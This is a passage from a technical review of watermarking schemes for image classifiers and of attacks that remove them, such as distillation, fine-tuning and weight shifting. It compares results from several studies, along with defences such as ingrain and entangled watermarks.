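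The attacker did not use the oracle, the verification key or the marked network's weights, all of which the unremovability game would have supplied. Shafieinejad and colleagues also gave the student the same layout as the teacher, because they thought a similar network was most likely to inherit a backdoor. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for the handwritten digits and the much larger VGG-16 for the CIFAR-10 photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, halving the data would have lowered accuracy by 10 points, so they let the owner's and attacker's training images overlap.

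They also made the game harder for the attacker to win. In their version of the ownership test, a model with 100 triggers, ten classes and an allowance of 10% passes with at least 80 matches, so an attacker could win the ordinary game with 79. For what they call full removal, the student can have at most 20 matches, the 10 expected by chance plus the allowance of 10.

The marked teachers gave nearly all of their triggers the chosen labels. The students did not:

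| Task and triggers | Student's retention | Accuracy lost (points) | Owner's training time | Student's training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logo | 9.6% | 0.3 | 3.5 min | 3.6 min |
| MNIST, noise | 8.5% | 0.2 | 2.6 min | 4.1 min |
| MNIST, abstract | 8.6% | 0.2 | 2.6 min | 5 min |
| CIFAR-10, logo | 8.1% | 3.7 | 166 min | 244 min |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 3.4% | 2.4 | 178 min | 208 min |
| CIFAR-10, abstract | 20% | 3 | 112 min | 158 min |
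| CIFAR-100, abstract | 1% | 1.2 | 203 min | 177 min |

With random labels, chance is 10% for the first six rows and 1% for the last. Logo and noise triggers all share one label, so their chance level can differ. A network that does not respond to the mark will score close to zero if none of the marked images actually belong to the chosen class, which may be why the noise pattern scored 3.4% on CIFAR-10. These students responded to the mark no more than an unmarked network plausibly would.

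The 20% for abstract pictures on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss as chance. If the trigger set had 100 pictures with random labels, as in the original scheme, an unrelated network would match 20 or more of the labels about once in 500 tries. That is unusual but possible among seven results, and Shafieinejad and colleagues report a single figure for each, with no spread over repeated runs. If the trigger set was much larger, luck is not a plausible explanation. Labels that were not random could also have raised the chance level, and testing an unmarked network on the same pictures would have shown whether they did.

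The other possibility is that some of the mark got through. Only the mistakes in the hard labels could carry information about the trigger set, and a VGG-16 trained on 25,000 photographs makes more mistakes than one trained on 50,000. Even so, 20% would be of little use to an owner, because it is far below the 90% that Adi and colleagues demand and also below the threshold of 30 out of 100 that keeps false accusations very rare. It meets the condition for full removal only if the allowance is at least 10%. The marked CIFAR-10 network of Adi and colleagues had an error rate of 6.2%, and if that were the allowance, 20% would be too high to count as full removal.

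### How much accuracy the student lost

In their introduction, Shafieinejad and colleagues write that an attacker can remove the watermark "without losing accuracy". This is fair for the digits, where the loss was at most 0.3 points, but on CIFAR-10 the loss was between 2.4 and 3.7 points. For a teacher that is right 90% of the time, losing 3.7 points means making 37% more mistakes, which would matter to some buyers of a classifier. The game requires only "about" the same accuracy and sets no limit on the loss, so whether the CIFAR-10 students win depends on how much loss one tolerates.

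The accuracy loss probably comes from learning from a teacher that is sometimes wrong and has little to do with the watermark. The owner and the attacker had the same number of images and used the same network architecture, so an attacker with true labels should have done about as well as the owner. Distilling an unmarked teacher in the same way would have confirmed this, but the paper reports no such control.

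On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by only 1.2 points, but that test was easier for the attacker. A network usually classifies most of its training images correctly, so the teacher's labels were probably close to the true ones for any of the attacker's images that were also in the owner's training set. The MNIST results are the cleanest evidence in the paper because the attacker's images were separate from the owner's, the student nearly matched the teacher's accuracy, and watermark retention was near chance for all three kinds of trigger.

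### Inaccurate teachers pass on more

Shafieinejad and colleagues also distilled the marked network repeatedly while it was still in training. Students of the early, inaccurate versions retained more of the watermark than students of the later ones. They explain this using the example of the logo watermark on MNIST. The stamped images made up about a tenth of the training data, all with the same label, for example "2". Together with the real 2s, about a fifth of the training examples were labelled "2". A network that has not yet learned the task well tends to predict the most common label, and its student learns the same bias.

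If this is right, the extra retention does not show that the student has learned to recognise the logo. A student that answers "2" too often will also give that answer for some stamped images, and an owner who counts only the matches would mistake this general bias for the watermark. The owner could distinguish the two by comparing the student's answers to the same digits with and without the logo.

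Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that a student can retain the watermark only through the teacher's inaccuracies, and that their attack would work against any perfectly accurate model. This is right for hard labels on ordinary inputs, because a perfect teacher gives the true labels regardless of the watermark key. It is not right for soft labels, because two perfect teachers can give different ones.

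### Five embedding methods and a smaller student

Yang and colleagues gave the student soft labels, which makes their test harder for the attacker in that respect. They trained the teacher, a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons each, on 80% of the MNIST training digits and kept the other 12,000 digits for the attacks. The student had 800 neurons in each hidden layer and learned from both the teacher's probabilities at temperature 5 and the true labels, the combination that Hinton and colleagues had used.

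They compared five earlier ways of embedding information in a network, four of which write it into the weights:

- Lowest bits: the owner overwrites the last binary digits of each weight. Song and colleagues, who devised the method, could fit 17.6 million bits into a network with 880,000 weights, which is 20 bits per weight, and lost only 0.14% of its accuracy.
- Signs: a penalty during training pushes each chosen weight to be positive or negative, depending on the bit it has to store.
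- Correlation: a similar penalty makes the weights rise and fall with a secret list of numbers.
- Random projection: this is the method of Uchida and colleagues, with 256 bits.

The fifth method used a trigger set of 1,000 synthetic images with labels the owner chose. To draw each image, a computer started in the centre of a blank image and moved one pixel at a time in random directions, giving each pixel on its path a random value.

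For the results, Yang and colleagues rescaled the share A of correct bits or trigger labels so that chance counts as zero:

Â = max((A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c), 0)

Here c is the number of possible values, which is 2 for a bit and 10 for a trigger label. A trigger-set retention of 10% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1, so the 20% in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Shafieinejad and colleagues would be 0.11.

| Embedding method | Before any attack | Distillation | Pruning | Rounding | Fine-tuning |
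|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bits | 1.00 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Signs | 1.00 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Correlation | 0.99 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Random projection | 0.80 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Trigger set | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every distilled student classified 98% of the test digits correctly, the same as the marked networks. The last three columns give results for copies of the marked network that were changed by pruning 40% of the weights, rounding the weights by two digits, or training further on the 12,000 digits. None of these changes affected accuracy on the trigger set, whereas distillation reduced it to chance. A designer who tested only the other three attacks would have had good reason to call the trigger set robust.

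Four of the five zeros appear to be inferred rather than measured, though the inference is safe. Yang and colleagues tested distillation only on watermarks in the model's answers, because the other four were held in the teacher's weights, and a student trained from scratch has none of those weights.

The zero for the trigger set is a strong result because the set was large. An unrelated network would match about 100 of the 1,000 triggers, with a standard deviation of 9.5, so even slight transfer of the watermark would have been visible. At a retention of 20%, the student would have matched 200. But the triggers were far from ordinary digits, and the soft labels covered only ordinary digits. The experiment shows that training on full probabilities does not necessarily transfer such a watermark, though a trigger set closer to the task might have survived better.

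The unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence of the teacher's value. The student also learned from 12,000 true labels, and MNIST is easy enough that the student might have done nearly as well without a teacher. Shafieinejad and colleagues provide better evidence because their students had no true labels.

In early 2026, Yang and colleagues published a longer journal version under the same title, with Tong Tang and Zhengyang Wu as additional authors. The figures above are from the 2019 version. Both versions also propose a remedy that builds the watermark into the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs.

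### Classifiers with nowhere separate to store a trigger

Both 2019 experiments used neural networks, which have spare capacity to store triggers separately from the task. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of classifier with much less room for this. A fixed random formula turns each input into a list of 10,000 numbers. The classifier stores one such list, called a prototype, for each class and picks the class whose prototype is closest in direction to the input's list.

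In the simplest version, Vanilla HDC, each prototype is the sum of the encoded training inputs of its class. Two others, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, go through the data several times and change the prototypes only after a mistake, adding a fraction of the input to the right prototype and subtracting it from the wrong one. In all three, the triggers and the task have to share a few prototypes.

Poursiami and colleagues added 50 triggers to the training data, repeating them until they made up 1% of the examples. The triggers were geometric patterns for image tasks and random lists of numbers for the other tasks, all with random labels. AdaptHD and OnlineHD learned almost all of them. Vanilla HDC did no better than chance, because the sum of the ordinary inputs outweighed the triggers. For it to learn them, triggers had to make up between 7.5% and 50% of the training examples, depending on the task.

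Poursiami and colleagues gave the owner 72% of the training data and the attacker 20%. The attacker trained a fresh student of the same type as the teacher, using the teacher's hard labels on its 20%. The researchers tested three kinds of hyperdimensional classifier, and a conventional neural network for comparison, on four tasks, and ran each of the 16 configurations three times.

| Task (number of classes) | Matches expected by chance | Matches needed to pass | Students' average matches | Accuracy lost (points) |
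|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 5.0 | 11 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 0.9 to 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing (10) | 5.0 | 11 | 4.0 to 5.3 | 1.3 to 3.5 |
| ISOLET, spoken letters (26) | 1.9 | 7 | 2.7 to 3.7 | 2.7 to 6.8 |
| UCI-HAR, smartphone motion data (6) | 8.3 | 16 | 7.7 to 9.3 | 2.0 to 5.6 |

All 48 students failed the test. The thresholds in the table keep false accusations below 1%, which Poursiami and colleagues checked with 36,000 trials per task on models unrelated to the trigger set. The test was lenient toward owners, requiring only 11 matches out of 50 on MNIST, compared with 45 under the rule of Adi and colleagues at an allowance of 10%.

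One of the 16 failures adds little evidence, because vanilla HDC on Fashion-MNIST failed a stricter test, with false accusations below one in a thousand, even before anyone copied it and with half as many triggers as ordinary training examples. The averages for spoken letters are all slightly above chance, but with 50 triggers and three runs per model, the excess is too small to support a conclusion. Some students also lost so much accuracy that they may not have been adequate copies. This loss is unsurprising, since the attacker had less than a third as much data as the owner.

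In the study, the hyperdimensional classifier didn't pass its mark on through distillation, although every trigger had altered the prototypes that also decide the ordinary answers. Distillation can therefore remove triggers even when they aren't stored in separate neurons. Poursiami and colleagues point out that the encoded triggers are almost at right angles to ordinary inputs. The changes they cause therefore rarely alter which class comes first for an ordinary input, and the hard label reveals only that class.

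Exact similarity scores would change the outcome, as they do for the linear classifier described earlier. A copier who knows the encoding formula could use 10,000 independent queries to work out the direction of every prototype, including the changes made by the triggers. Poursiami and colleagues used only hard labels, so their result does not apply to a teacher that returns precise scores.

### What is left of the claims

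Unremovability, as Adi and colleagues first defined it, fails even without distillation, because the oracle lets an attacker train a network from scratch. The experiments of Shafieinejad and colleagues matter because they removed the watermark by distillation without the oracle. On MNIST the student networks lost almost no accuracy, so dropping the oracle from the definition is not enough to save the claim. The definition concerns what happens as n grows, which experiments on networks of fixed size cannot test, but a defender would have to explain why larger networks should behave differently.

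The label-limited version of persistence also fails, unless labels from the teacher count as access to the true labels. Arguably they do, since a teacher as accurate as the marked network of Adi and colleagues would label about 23,450 of 25,000 new photographs correctly, which for most purposes is as good as hiring people to label them. But then the restriction would not distinguish between attackers, because every attacker in the game holds an accurate network, can query it without limit, and so would have access to the true labels.

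It makes more sense not to count the teacher's answers as oracle queries. The limit on the oracle is meant to describe an attacker who lacks the means to label data, and that attacker gains from using the teacher instead. On that reading, Shafieinejad and colleagues refuted the claim directly, while the experiment of Yang and colleagues doesn't bear on it, because their student also had true labels. An owner could try to repair the claim by restricting the teacher's answers too, but that works only for a network behind an interface, since anyone who has the model file can run it to label inputs.

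The computing times in the first table support Guo and Potkonjak's claim about cost. Training the student took between 0.87 and 1.9 times as long as training the marked network, and in six of the seven cases it took longer. Guo and Potkonjak's conclusion that an attacker would rather build a model independently does not follow, because computation is only one of the costs. Shafieinejad and colleagues reply that preparing data can cost as much as training or more, and cite a 2016 survey in which data scientists spent about 80% of their time preparing and managing data.

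The reply is right in principle, but the survey figure exaggerates the saving. A copier still has to find suitable photographs and discard the bad ones. Using the teacher saves only the labelling, and the copier may have to pay for each of its answers. None of these studies estimated the cost of the labelling or the answers. The claim should therefore be narrowed to say that removing a watermark by distillation saves little where labels are cheap, but may save a great deal where only specialists can provide them.

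The claim that owners can easily verify a stolen service holds when the thief runs a copy of the original file, but a distilled student can provide nearly the same service and fail the verification test. Distillation does not weaken the scheme's protection against false ownership claims, because a student that has lost the owner's mark does not help anyone forge a key.

The remaining version of persistence, on which the theorem relies, is the time-limited one. Distillation technically violates it, because the procedure produces a good unmarked student from a good marked teacher but a useless student from a useless teacher, which shows that the marked network helped. But an absurd algorithm would violate it too, such as one that trains a new network from scratch whenever its input is accurate and returns nonsense otherwise. The definition is only meaningful for attacks much faster than training,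 and none of the students above came close to that speed. Shafieinejad and colleagues had a faster attack, which took 20 minutes against the logo on CIFAR-10, compared with 166 minutes for the owner's training, but it started from the copied weights.

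## Attacks on copied weights and the comparison of eleven schemes

An attacker who has a copy of the network's file does not need to train a student, because the copy already does the task. The attacker only has to change the copy until it fails the ownership test. This requires more access than distillation, which works through an interface, but often much less data and computing time. The unremovability game of Adi and colleagues also covers such attacks.

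### Finding and overwriting a mark in the weights

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019) found in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* that embedding Uchida and colleagues' watermark in a network's weights changes the statistical distribution of those weights. An attacker can use this change to detect the watermark and estimate its length, and then remove it by overwriting it.

A simplified calculation shows why the weights reveal the watermark's length. Suppose training writes each bit by adding or subtracting a small multiple c of that bit's key row, and the key's entries are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1. After n bits, each averaged weight has moved by a sum of n random terms, which has a standard deviation of c√n. Longer marks therefore spread the weights more widely. An attacker who has embedded marks of known length in other networks can compare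 their spread with that of the copied weights to estimate the length without knowing the key.

Later evidence on overwriting is less favourable to the attacker. Lukas and colleagues included overwriting in their comparison, but the only one of their attacks on the weights that removed this mark was a new one they call weight shifting. The owner reads the bits from the average of the layer's filters, so if the attacker subtracts slightly more than this average from every filter, the new average points the opposite way and every bit flips. Fine-tuning then repairs the accuracy. An owner could also test for a perfectly inverted string, which would be as suspicious as the original, though the fine-tuning may scramble some of the bits.

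DeepSigns stores its bits in the activity of an inner layer. Lukas and colleagues defeated it with an even simpler attack, shuffling the neurons of the hidden layers. This leaves every answer unchanged but reorders the activity, so the owner can no longer read the bits with the key.

### Making a copied network forget its triggers

Shafieinejad and colleagues removed trigger-set marks from copied networks in two stages. They first trained the copy with a strong penalty on large weights, which damages what it has memorised and lowers its accuracy. They then fine-tuned it to restore the accuracy. The marked network supplied the labels. Removing the logo mark on CIFAR-10 took 20 minutes, about a twelfth of the time their distillation took, so this attack is better evidence against the time-limited form of persistence.

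But the attack needs plenty of data. Liu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data*, object that it assumes the attacker has as many suitable images as the owner's training set. When Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Dehydration*, tried it with 1,000 images on a CIFAR-10 network marked with abstract pictures, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 55.4% and the mark was still detectable. When Lukas and colleagues used a third of the training images, the attack removed the abstract-picture mark on both of their datasets within their accuracy limit, but a mark made of unrelated images survived on both.

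Shafieinejad and colleagues also trained a classifier on marked and unmarked networks to detect watermarks. On MNIST it distinguished the two without error. They used 294 training networks in one case and 113 in another. At about three minutes per MNIST network, even 113 would take more than five hours to train, far longer than distilling a single student. An attacker who only wants to remove a watermark could skip detection and run the removal. The detector matters more as evidence that a trigger set leaves traces in the network that someone without the triggers can find.

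Liu and colleagues tried to remove watermarks using fewer images. A logo covers part of a photograph, so they filled random rectangles in clean photographs with noise and trained the copied network to classify them correctly. They also penalised differences between the network's internal features for the damaged and intact versions. With 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, one version of the method cut watermark retention from nearly 100% to 8% for a logo, 1% for a noise pattern and 16% for unrelated images. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.2 and 2.8 points respectively. With 10% of the images, the same version cut retention for the logo only to 48%.

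Lu and colleagues needed even less, because they recovered something like the triggers from the network itself. They started from arbitrary images and adjusted the pixels until the network firmly assigned each image to a class. Some of the results resembled the secret triggers, including the white patches used in one scheme. They then fine-tuned the network to give these images other labels. Other recovered images looked more like ordinary members of the class and could replace missing training data.

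They report retention on a scale that Lukas and colleagues devised, which puts every scheme's detection threshold at 50%. If x is the share of triggers that get the chosen label and θ is the threshold, the score is

S = 1 − (1 − x) / (2(1 − θ))

or zero if this is negative. With a threshold of 15%, retention of 10%, which is chance for ten classes, gives a score of 47%. A score just under 50% can therefore mean that nothing of the mark is left.

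With 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 2% of the training set, Lu and colleagues brought all ten marks they tested below 50%. They required the network to keep 90% of its original accuracy, which is lenient to the attacker. If the attacker could lose at most five points of accuracy, two of the ten attacks would fail, because the one on the abstract pictures lowered accuracy by 7.9 points and the one on Guo and Potkonjak's scheme lowered it by 5.5. With no images, they removed the five marks whose triggers share a single label, and accuracy fell by 3.3 to 5.5 points.

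An owner can counter this attack with decoys, because the attack treats marks with one label differently from marks with many. When Lu and colleagues added 200 decoy triggers, all with the same label, to a many-label mark, the attack applied the wrong treatment and the mark's score stayed above 95%. The decoys lowered accuracy by about three points on average.

They also ran ordinary distillation with the same small sets of images. The table gives the results for a CIFAR-10 network that was 93.0% accurate and carried a Frontier Stitching watermark, which uses slightly altered photographs as triggers.

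| Share of the training images available | Accuracy after Neural Dehydration | Accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.1% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 63.5% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 71.8% |
| 33% | 92.8% | 86.7% |

Both methods brought the watermark's score to about 50% or lower in every row. An attacker with the weights and 1,000 images got a better classifier than one who distilled with a third of the training set.

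### One test for eleven schemes

Designers had mostly tested their schemes against attacks of their own choosing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the original evaluations of 11 such schemes and list only one whose designers had tried a student trained from scratch. Lukas and colleagues set out to run eleven schemes, including marks in the weights, against a common set of attacks. They defined success with a game:

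1. The owner receives one of two accurate, unmarked networks and embeds a watermark in it.
2. The attacker receives the marked network, or access to its answers, and derives a new network from it.
3. A coin toss decides whether the owner has to test the attacker's network or the other unmarked one.
4. The attacker wins if the owner's verdict is right no more often than a guess would be, apart from a small allowance.

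In this game, unlike that of Adi and colleagues, false accusations also count against the owner. A test that flagged every network as a copy would catch all copies but be right only half the time. The attacker has unlimited computing time but true labels for at most a third of the data.

Most of the original papers gave no usable threshold for the ownership test, so Lukas and colleagues measured one. They generated 100 random keys per scheme, each with 100 bits or triggers, and tested them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked networks for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a normal distribution to the matches and set the threshold so that an unmarked network would pass 5% of the time. For abstract pictures on CIFAR-10, the threshold was 15.0%, close to the 14.9% that the binomial distribution predicts.

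A false accusation rate of one in twenty is far too high for a real dispute. But because the test is so lenient, a mark that fails it can have very little left, which makes the removals in this comparison convincing. A mark listed as surviving may still be too weak to support an accusation.

An attack counted as successful only if it lowered accuracy by no more than five percentage points. The original networks had an accuracy of 94.20% on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet. Attackers who modified the weights had a third of the training images, while those who trained a student had all of the images but not the true labels. Attackers and owners could both tune their methods, and a scheme counted as robust only if the owner could find settings that withstood every attack.

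None of the eleven schemes achieved this. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark of Jia and colleagues, which ties the triggers to the ordinary task, and by at most two for the others. No single attack removed every mark on both datasets, but combining transfer learning with label smoothing did. In transfer learning, the student starts from a network trained on other photographs. Label smoothing mixes each label with equal probabilities for all classes.

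Transfer learning on ImageNet took 23 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $10 at the time, compared with 100 hours and $43 for training from scratch. This weakens the argument that removing a mark costs as much as training, though an honest developer could also save time by starting from a pretrained network.

### The marks that survived copying

Three of the copying attacks differ only in the student, which had fresh weights and the teacher's architecture, fresh weights and a different architecture, or pretrained weights. The table shows the result for each scheme. "Survived" means that the attack failed, either because the mark was still detectable or because the student lost more than five points.

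| Scheme | Threshold on CIFAR-10 / ImageNet | Same architecture | Different architecture | Pretrained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | 7.2% / 0.2% | removed | removed | removed |
| Noise pattern | 48.7% / 2.3% | removed | removed | survived on ImageNet |
| Unrelated images | 14.9% / 0.7% | removed | removed | removed |
| Abstract pictures | 15.0% / 0.7% | removed | removed | removed |
| Entangled watermark | 5.2% / 16.4% | survived on both | survived on ImageNet | removed |
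| Frontier Stitching | 53.3% / 71.6% | survived on ImageNet | survived on ImageNet | removed |
| Blackmarks | 62.3% / 80.7% | removed | survived on ImageNet | survived on ImageNet |
| DeepMarks | 39.6% / 31.8% | removed | removed | removed |
| DeepSigns | 52.5% / 58.5% | removed | removed | removed |
| Uchida | 58.0% / 58.2% | removed | removed | removed |
| DAWN | 16.4% / 0.6% | survived on CIFAR-10 | survived on CIFAR-10 | survived on CIFAR-10 |

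Two entries are uncertain because Lukas and colleagues contradict themselves. In their discussion, they describe Blackmarks as robust against a fresh student of the same architecture, but their summary table lists it as removed. They also write that transfer learning removes every mark on CIFAR-10, but the table shows that DAWN survives it.

Distillation therefore does not remove every watermark, but the exceptions follow a pattern. On both datasets, distillation into a fresh student removed the four marks made of logos, noise, unrelated images and abstract pictures, and the three stored in the weights or activations. These students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, so the marks disappeared even when the soft labels were not hidden. All seven schemes were designed to leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged. By contrast, the entangled watermark and DAWN, which deliberately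 returns some wrong labels, both change what the copier trains on.

The results for Frontier Stitching and Blackmarks are harder to interpret. Their triggers are adversarial examples, photographs with small changes calculated to push them towards or across the boundary between two classes. Teaching the network these triggers moves the boundary, which could alter its probabilities for nearby ordinary photographs and so pass the watermark to a student. But Frontier Stitching labels its triggers with their true classes, and a good classifier gets many of them right anyway. Lukas and colleagues also set the ImageNet thresholds using public networks, some of them old and much less accurate, such as AlexNet. A strong student might therefore pass without having inherited the watermark. Distilling an unmarked teacher and testing its student on the same triggers would show whether this happens.

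The noise pattern's survival on ImageNet may mean even less. The threshold was 2.3%, so three matches out of 100 were enough to count as survival. The triggers were noisy photographs of tiger sharks labeled "stingray", a mistake that a network without a watermark could also make.

The noise pattern also gave erratic results when Lu and colleagues distilled CIFAR-10 networks. Its score was 25% with 2% of the training images, 89% with 5%, 18% with 10% and 81% with a third. Each student seems likelier to have put most noisy images in a single class, which was sometimes the one the owner had chosen, than to have inherited the mark. An inherited mark should not disappear and return as the amount of data increases. The high CIFAR-10 threshold of 48.7% suggests that unmarked networks also put most noisy images in one class.

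The entangled watermark survived in a student trained from scratch but not in a pretrained one. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the mark lies in low-level features, such as edges and textures, which a pretrained student already has and does not relearn from the teacher. But their pretrained student also had a different architecture from the teacher, and on CIFAR-10 a change of architecture was enough to remove the mark. Only the ImageNet result suggests that the pretrained weights themselves were responsible, because there the mark survived a change of architecture.

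A more serious exception arose in another attack, in which Lukas and colleagues trained the student only on Open Images, a large collection of general photographs, using labels from the CIFAR-10 teacher. The three marks in the weights and inner activity disappeared, but the trigger-set marks survived, including the logo and the abstract pictures. The students must have been accurate enough, because otherwise the first three removals would not have counted. This attack violates the premise that the copier sends ordinary inputs, and some of the Open Images photographs may have resembled triggers.

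Lee and colleagues obtained similar results. Their copier had half of the test set and filled out the rest with images from another collection, such as photographs of clothing for a network that reads digits. Students trained on the teacher's labels for this mixture gave the chosen label to these shares of the triggers:

| Triggers | MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 99.8% | 100% | 95.3% |
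| Abstract pictures | 41% | 35% | 24% |
| Logo | 82.9% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Entangled watermark | 99.9% | 75.8% | 52.0% |

If all the unrelated images have the same label, the teacher can learn to put anything unrelated to the task in that class, and the student can then learn this rule from the copier's own unrelated images. The abstract pictures follow no such rule, but their retention was still well above chance. A high figure does not always show inheritance. The entangled teacher for CIFAR-10 gave the chosen label to only 15.5% of its triggers, so its student can hardly have inherited more of the watermark than that.

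Lee and colleagues tested 11 schemes on each of five datasets, which gave 55 marked networks, and excluded copies that lost more than five points of accuracy. They set no single threshold for how much retention proves ownership. If 10% is enough, distillation defeated 16 marks and fine-tuning the copied weights defeated 19. If the owner needs 80%, the totals rise to 26 and 36. Distillation defeated fewer marks partly because its students for the two tasks with the most classes lost too much accuracy to be counted.

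They also let the attacker know the scheme but not the triggers. This attacker made imitation triggers and trained the copy to give them random labels. On CIFAR-10, that reduced the student's retention of the unrelated images from 95.3% to 9.0%, but on traffic signs retention stayed at 100%. Fine-tuning a copied traffic-sign network with imitation triggers failed in the same way until Lee and colleagues left out the foreign images. Retention then fell to zero with no loss of accuracy.

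## Watermarks built into the answers to ordinary inputs

Distillation removed the early trigger-set marks because the marked teacher labelled ordinary inputs much as an unmarked one would have. The obvious remedy is to make the labels a copier collects depend on the owner's key. For this to work, training on those labels must also give the student some behaviour that the owner can test for.

### Ingrain: a teacher that imitates a second network

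Yang and colleagues published such a remedy, called ingrain, together with their distillation attack. The owner trains two networks, the classifier and an "ingrainer" with the same architecture. The ingrainer is trained only on the trigger set, 1,000 synthetic images with chosen labels, until it has memorised them. Because it is not trained on handwritten digits, its outputs for them are useless for the task, but they still depend on the key because the trigger set shaped the ingrainer's weights.

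The owner then freezes the ingrainer and trains the classifier to name the true class of each ordinary image and to match the ingrainer's answer to the same image. The loss is

L = (1/|D|) Σ [ℓ(F(x), y) + λ ℓ(F_T(x), G(x))]

Here D is the ordinary training data, ℓ is the usual classification loss, and y is the true class. F(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities, and G(x) is the ingrainer's. F_T(x) is the classifier's list at a higher temperature, 10 in the experiments, and λ sets the weight given to imitating the ingrainer. The high temperature puts the mark into the small probabilities, which a copier will bring out again by softening the labels. The owner also adds the triggers to the training data, so the classifier itself learns them.

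In the main comparison on MNIST, retention after distillation was 0 for an ordinary trigger set and 0.23 for the ingrained one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full retention. A score of 0.23 means about 306 matches out of 1,000, compared with 100 expected by chance. That is too many to be luck, but the student would still easily be cleared under the 90% rule of Adi and colleagues. The teacher's accuracy fell from 98% to 97%.

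A larger λ increases retention, and the teacher pays for it:

| λ | MNIST: teacher's accuracy | MNIST: student's retention | CIFAR-10: teacher's accuracy | CIFAR-10: student's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger set | 98% | 0.04 | 83% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 0.23 | 82% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.27 | 81% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.30 | 79% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 95% | 0.34 | 76% | 0.15 |
| 8 | 93% | 0.34 | 71% | 0.18 |

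(The first row has 0.04 for MNIST where the main comparison has 0. The student of an unmarked teacher scored 0.02, so little or nothing got through either way.)

On CIFAR-10, λ = 8 is a poor tradeoff. The marked network reaches 71% accuracy, compared with 84% for an unmarked one, and the student still matches only about a quarter of the triggers. Setting λ = 1 is more sensible because it lowers accuracy by only three points, and the student matches about 179 of 1,000 triggers, which is still far more than chance would produce.

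Larger trigger sets had lower retention. On MNIST with λ = 8, retention fell from 0.34 to 0.09 when the trigger set grew to 10,000. But the number of matches beyond chance rose from about 300 to about 780, which gave the owner more evidence. It looks as if the student can absorb only a limited amount of the key, and a larger set divides that amount among more triggers.

Ingrain can also make a watermark in copied weights less resistant to fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network trained with λ = 8, retention fell from 1 to 0.83, whereas the ordinary trigger set survived intact. They explain that fine-tuning continues training without the imitation term, so the network gradually loses what it learned from that term.

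### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues try to reduce the separation inside the teacher by making its layers represent triggers in much the same way as genuine examples of the class the triggers are supposed to pass for.

The owner might stamp a small white square on pictures of the digit 1 and label them "9". Ordinary training would put the stamped 1s in a cluster of their own, well away from the real 9s. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss, which measures how well two groups of points are separated:

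SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

The points x₁ to x_N are the outputs of one layer for N images, some of them stamped 1s and the others real 9s. Each exponential turns a squared distance into a closeness, which is 1 for identical points and nearly 0 for distant ones. The temperature T sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. The denominator sums the closeness of point i to every other point k, while the numerator includes only the other points j in i's own group. The fraction is the share of point i's total closeness that comes from its own group.

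Take two stamped 1s and two real 9s. If the groups are far apart, each point's only close neighbour is its partner, the fraction is 1, and the loss is −log 1 = 0. If all four points coincide, one of each point's three neighbours is its partner, the fraction is 1/3, and the loss is log 3 ≈ 1.10. A classifier normally benefits from a low value, but this owner wants a high one and so subtracts the term from the training loss:

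L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

L_CE is the cross-entropy, the sum runs over the layers, and κ sets the strength of the entanglement. The training then repeats three steps until the loss settles:

1. Train on several batches of ordinary data with κ = 0, so that only the task counts.
2. Train on one batch of stamped 1s and real 9s, all with the label "9", using the full loss.
3. Adjust the temperature of each layer by following the gradient of its SNNL.

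The owner must also choose triggers that unmarked networks will not classify as the target class. A horizontal line at the top of a 1, for example, makes it look like a 7. The method puts the square where it has the most influence on the SNNL, and can then alter the pixels so that an unmarked network is less likely to output "9".

The copier in the main experiment had the teacher label its own training inputs and trained a student on those labels. The baseline in the table is a network with triggers but no entanglement. All retention figures are percentages minus the rate at which unmarked networks give the chosen label.

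| Task | Accuracy lost compared with baseline (points) | Entangled teacher's retention | Its student's retention | Baseline student's retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 99.9 | 65.68 | 0.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.17 | 87.83 | 58.1 | 8.96 |
| Speech Commands (spoken words) | 0.61 | 96.49 | 41.65 | 3.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper network | 3.31 | 94.24 | 24.63 | 5.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 | 25.74 | 18.74 | 7.83 |
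| CIFAR-100 | 0.26 | 67.87 | 21.55 | 8.31 |
| Average | 0.81 | 78.7 | 38.39 | 5.77 |

The first three rows are good evidence that entanglement helps. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is weaker. The teacher itself gave the chosen label to only 25.74% of the triggers, and the student kept nearly three quarters of that, so the weak point was getting the mark into the teacher. The results also varied widely, with reported spreads of ±12.3 and ±14.2 points for the two CIFAR-10 students, larger than the 10.9-point difference between them.

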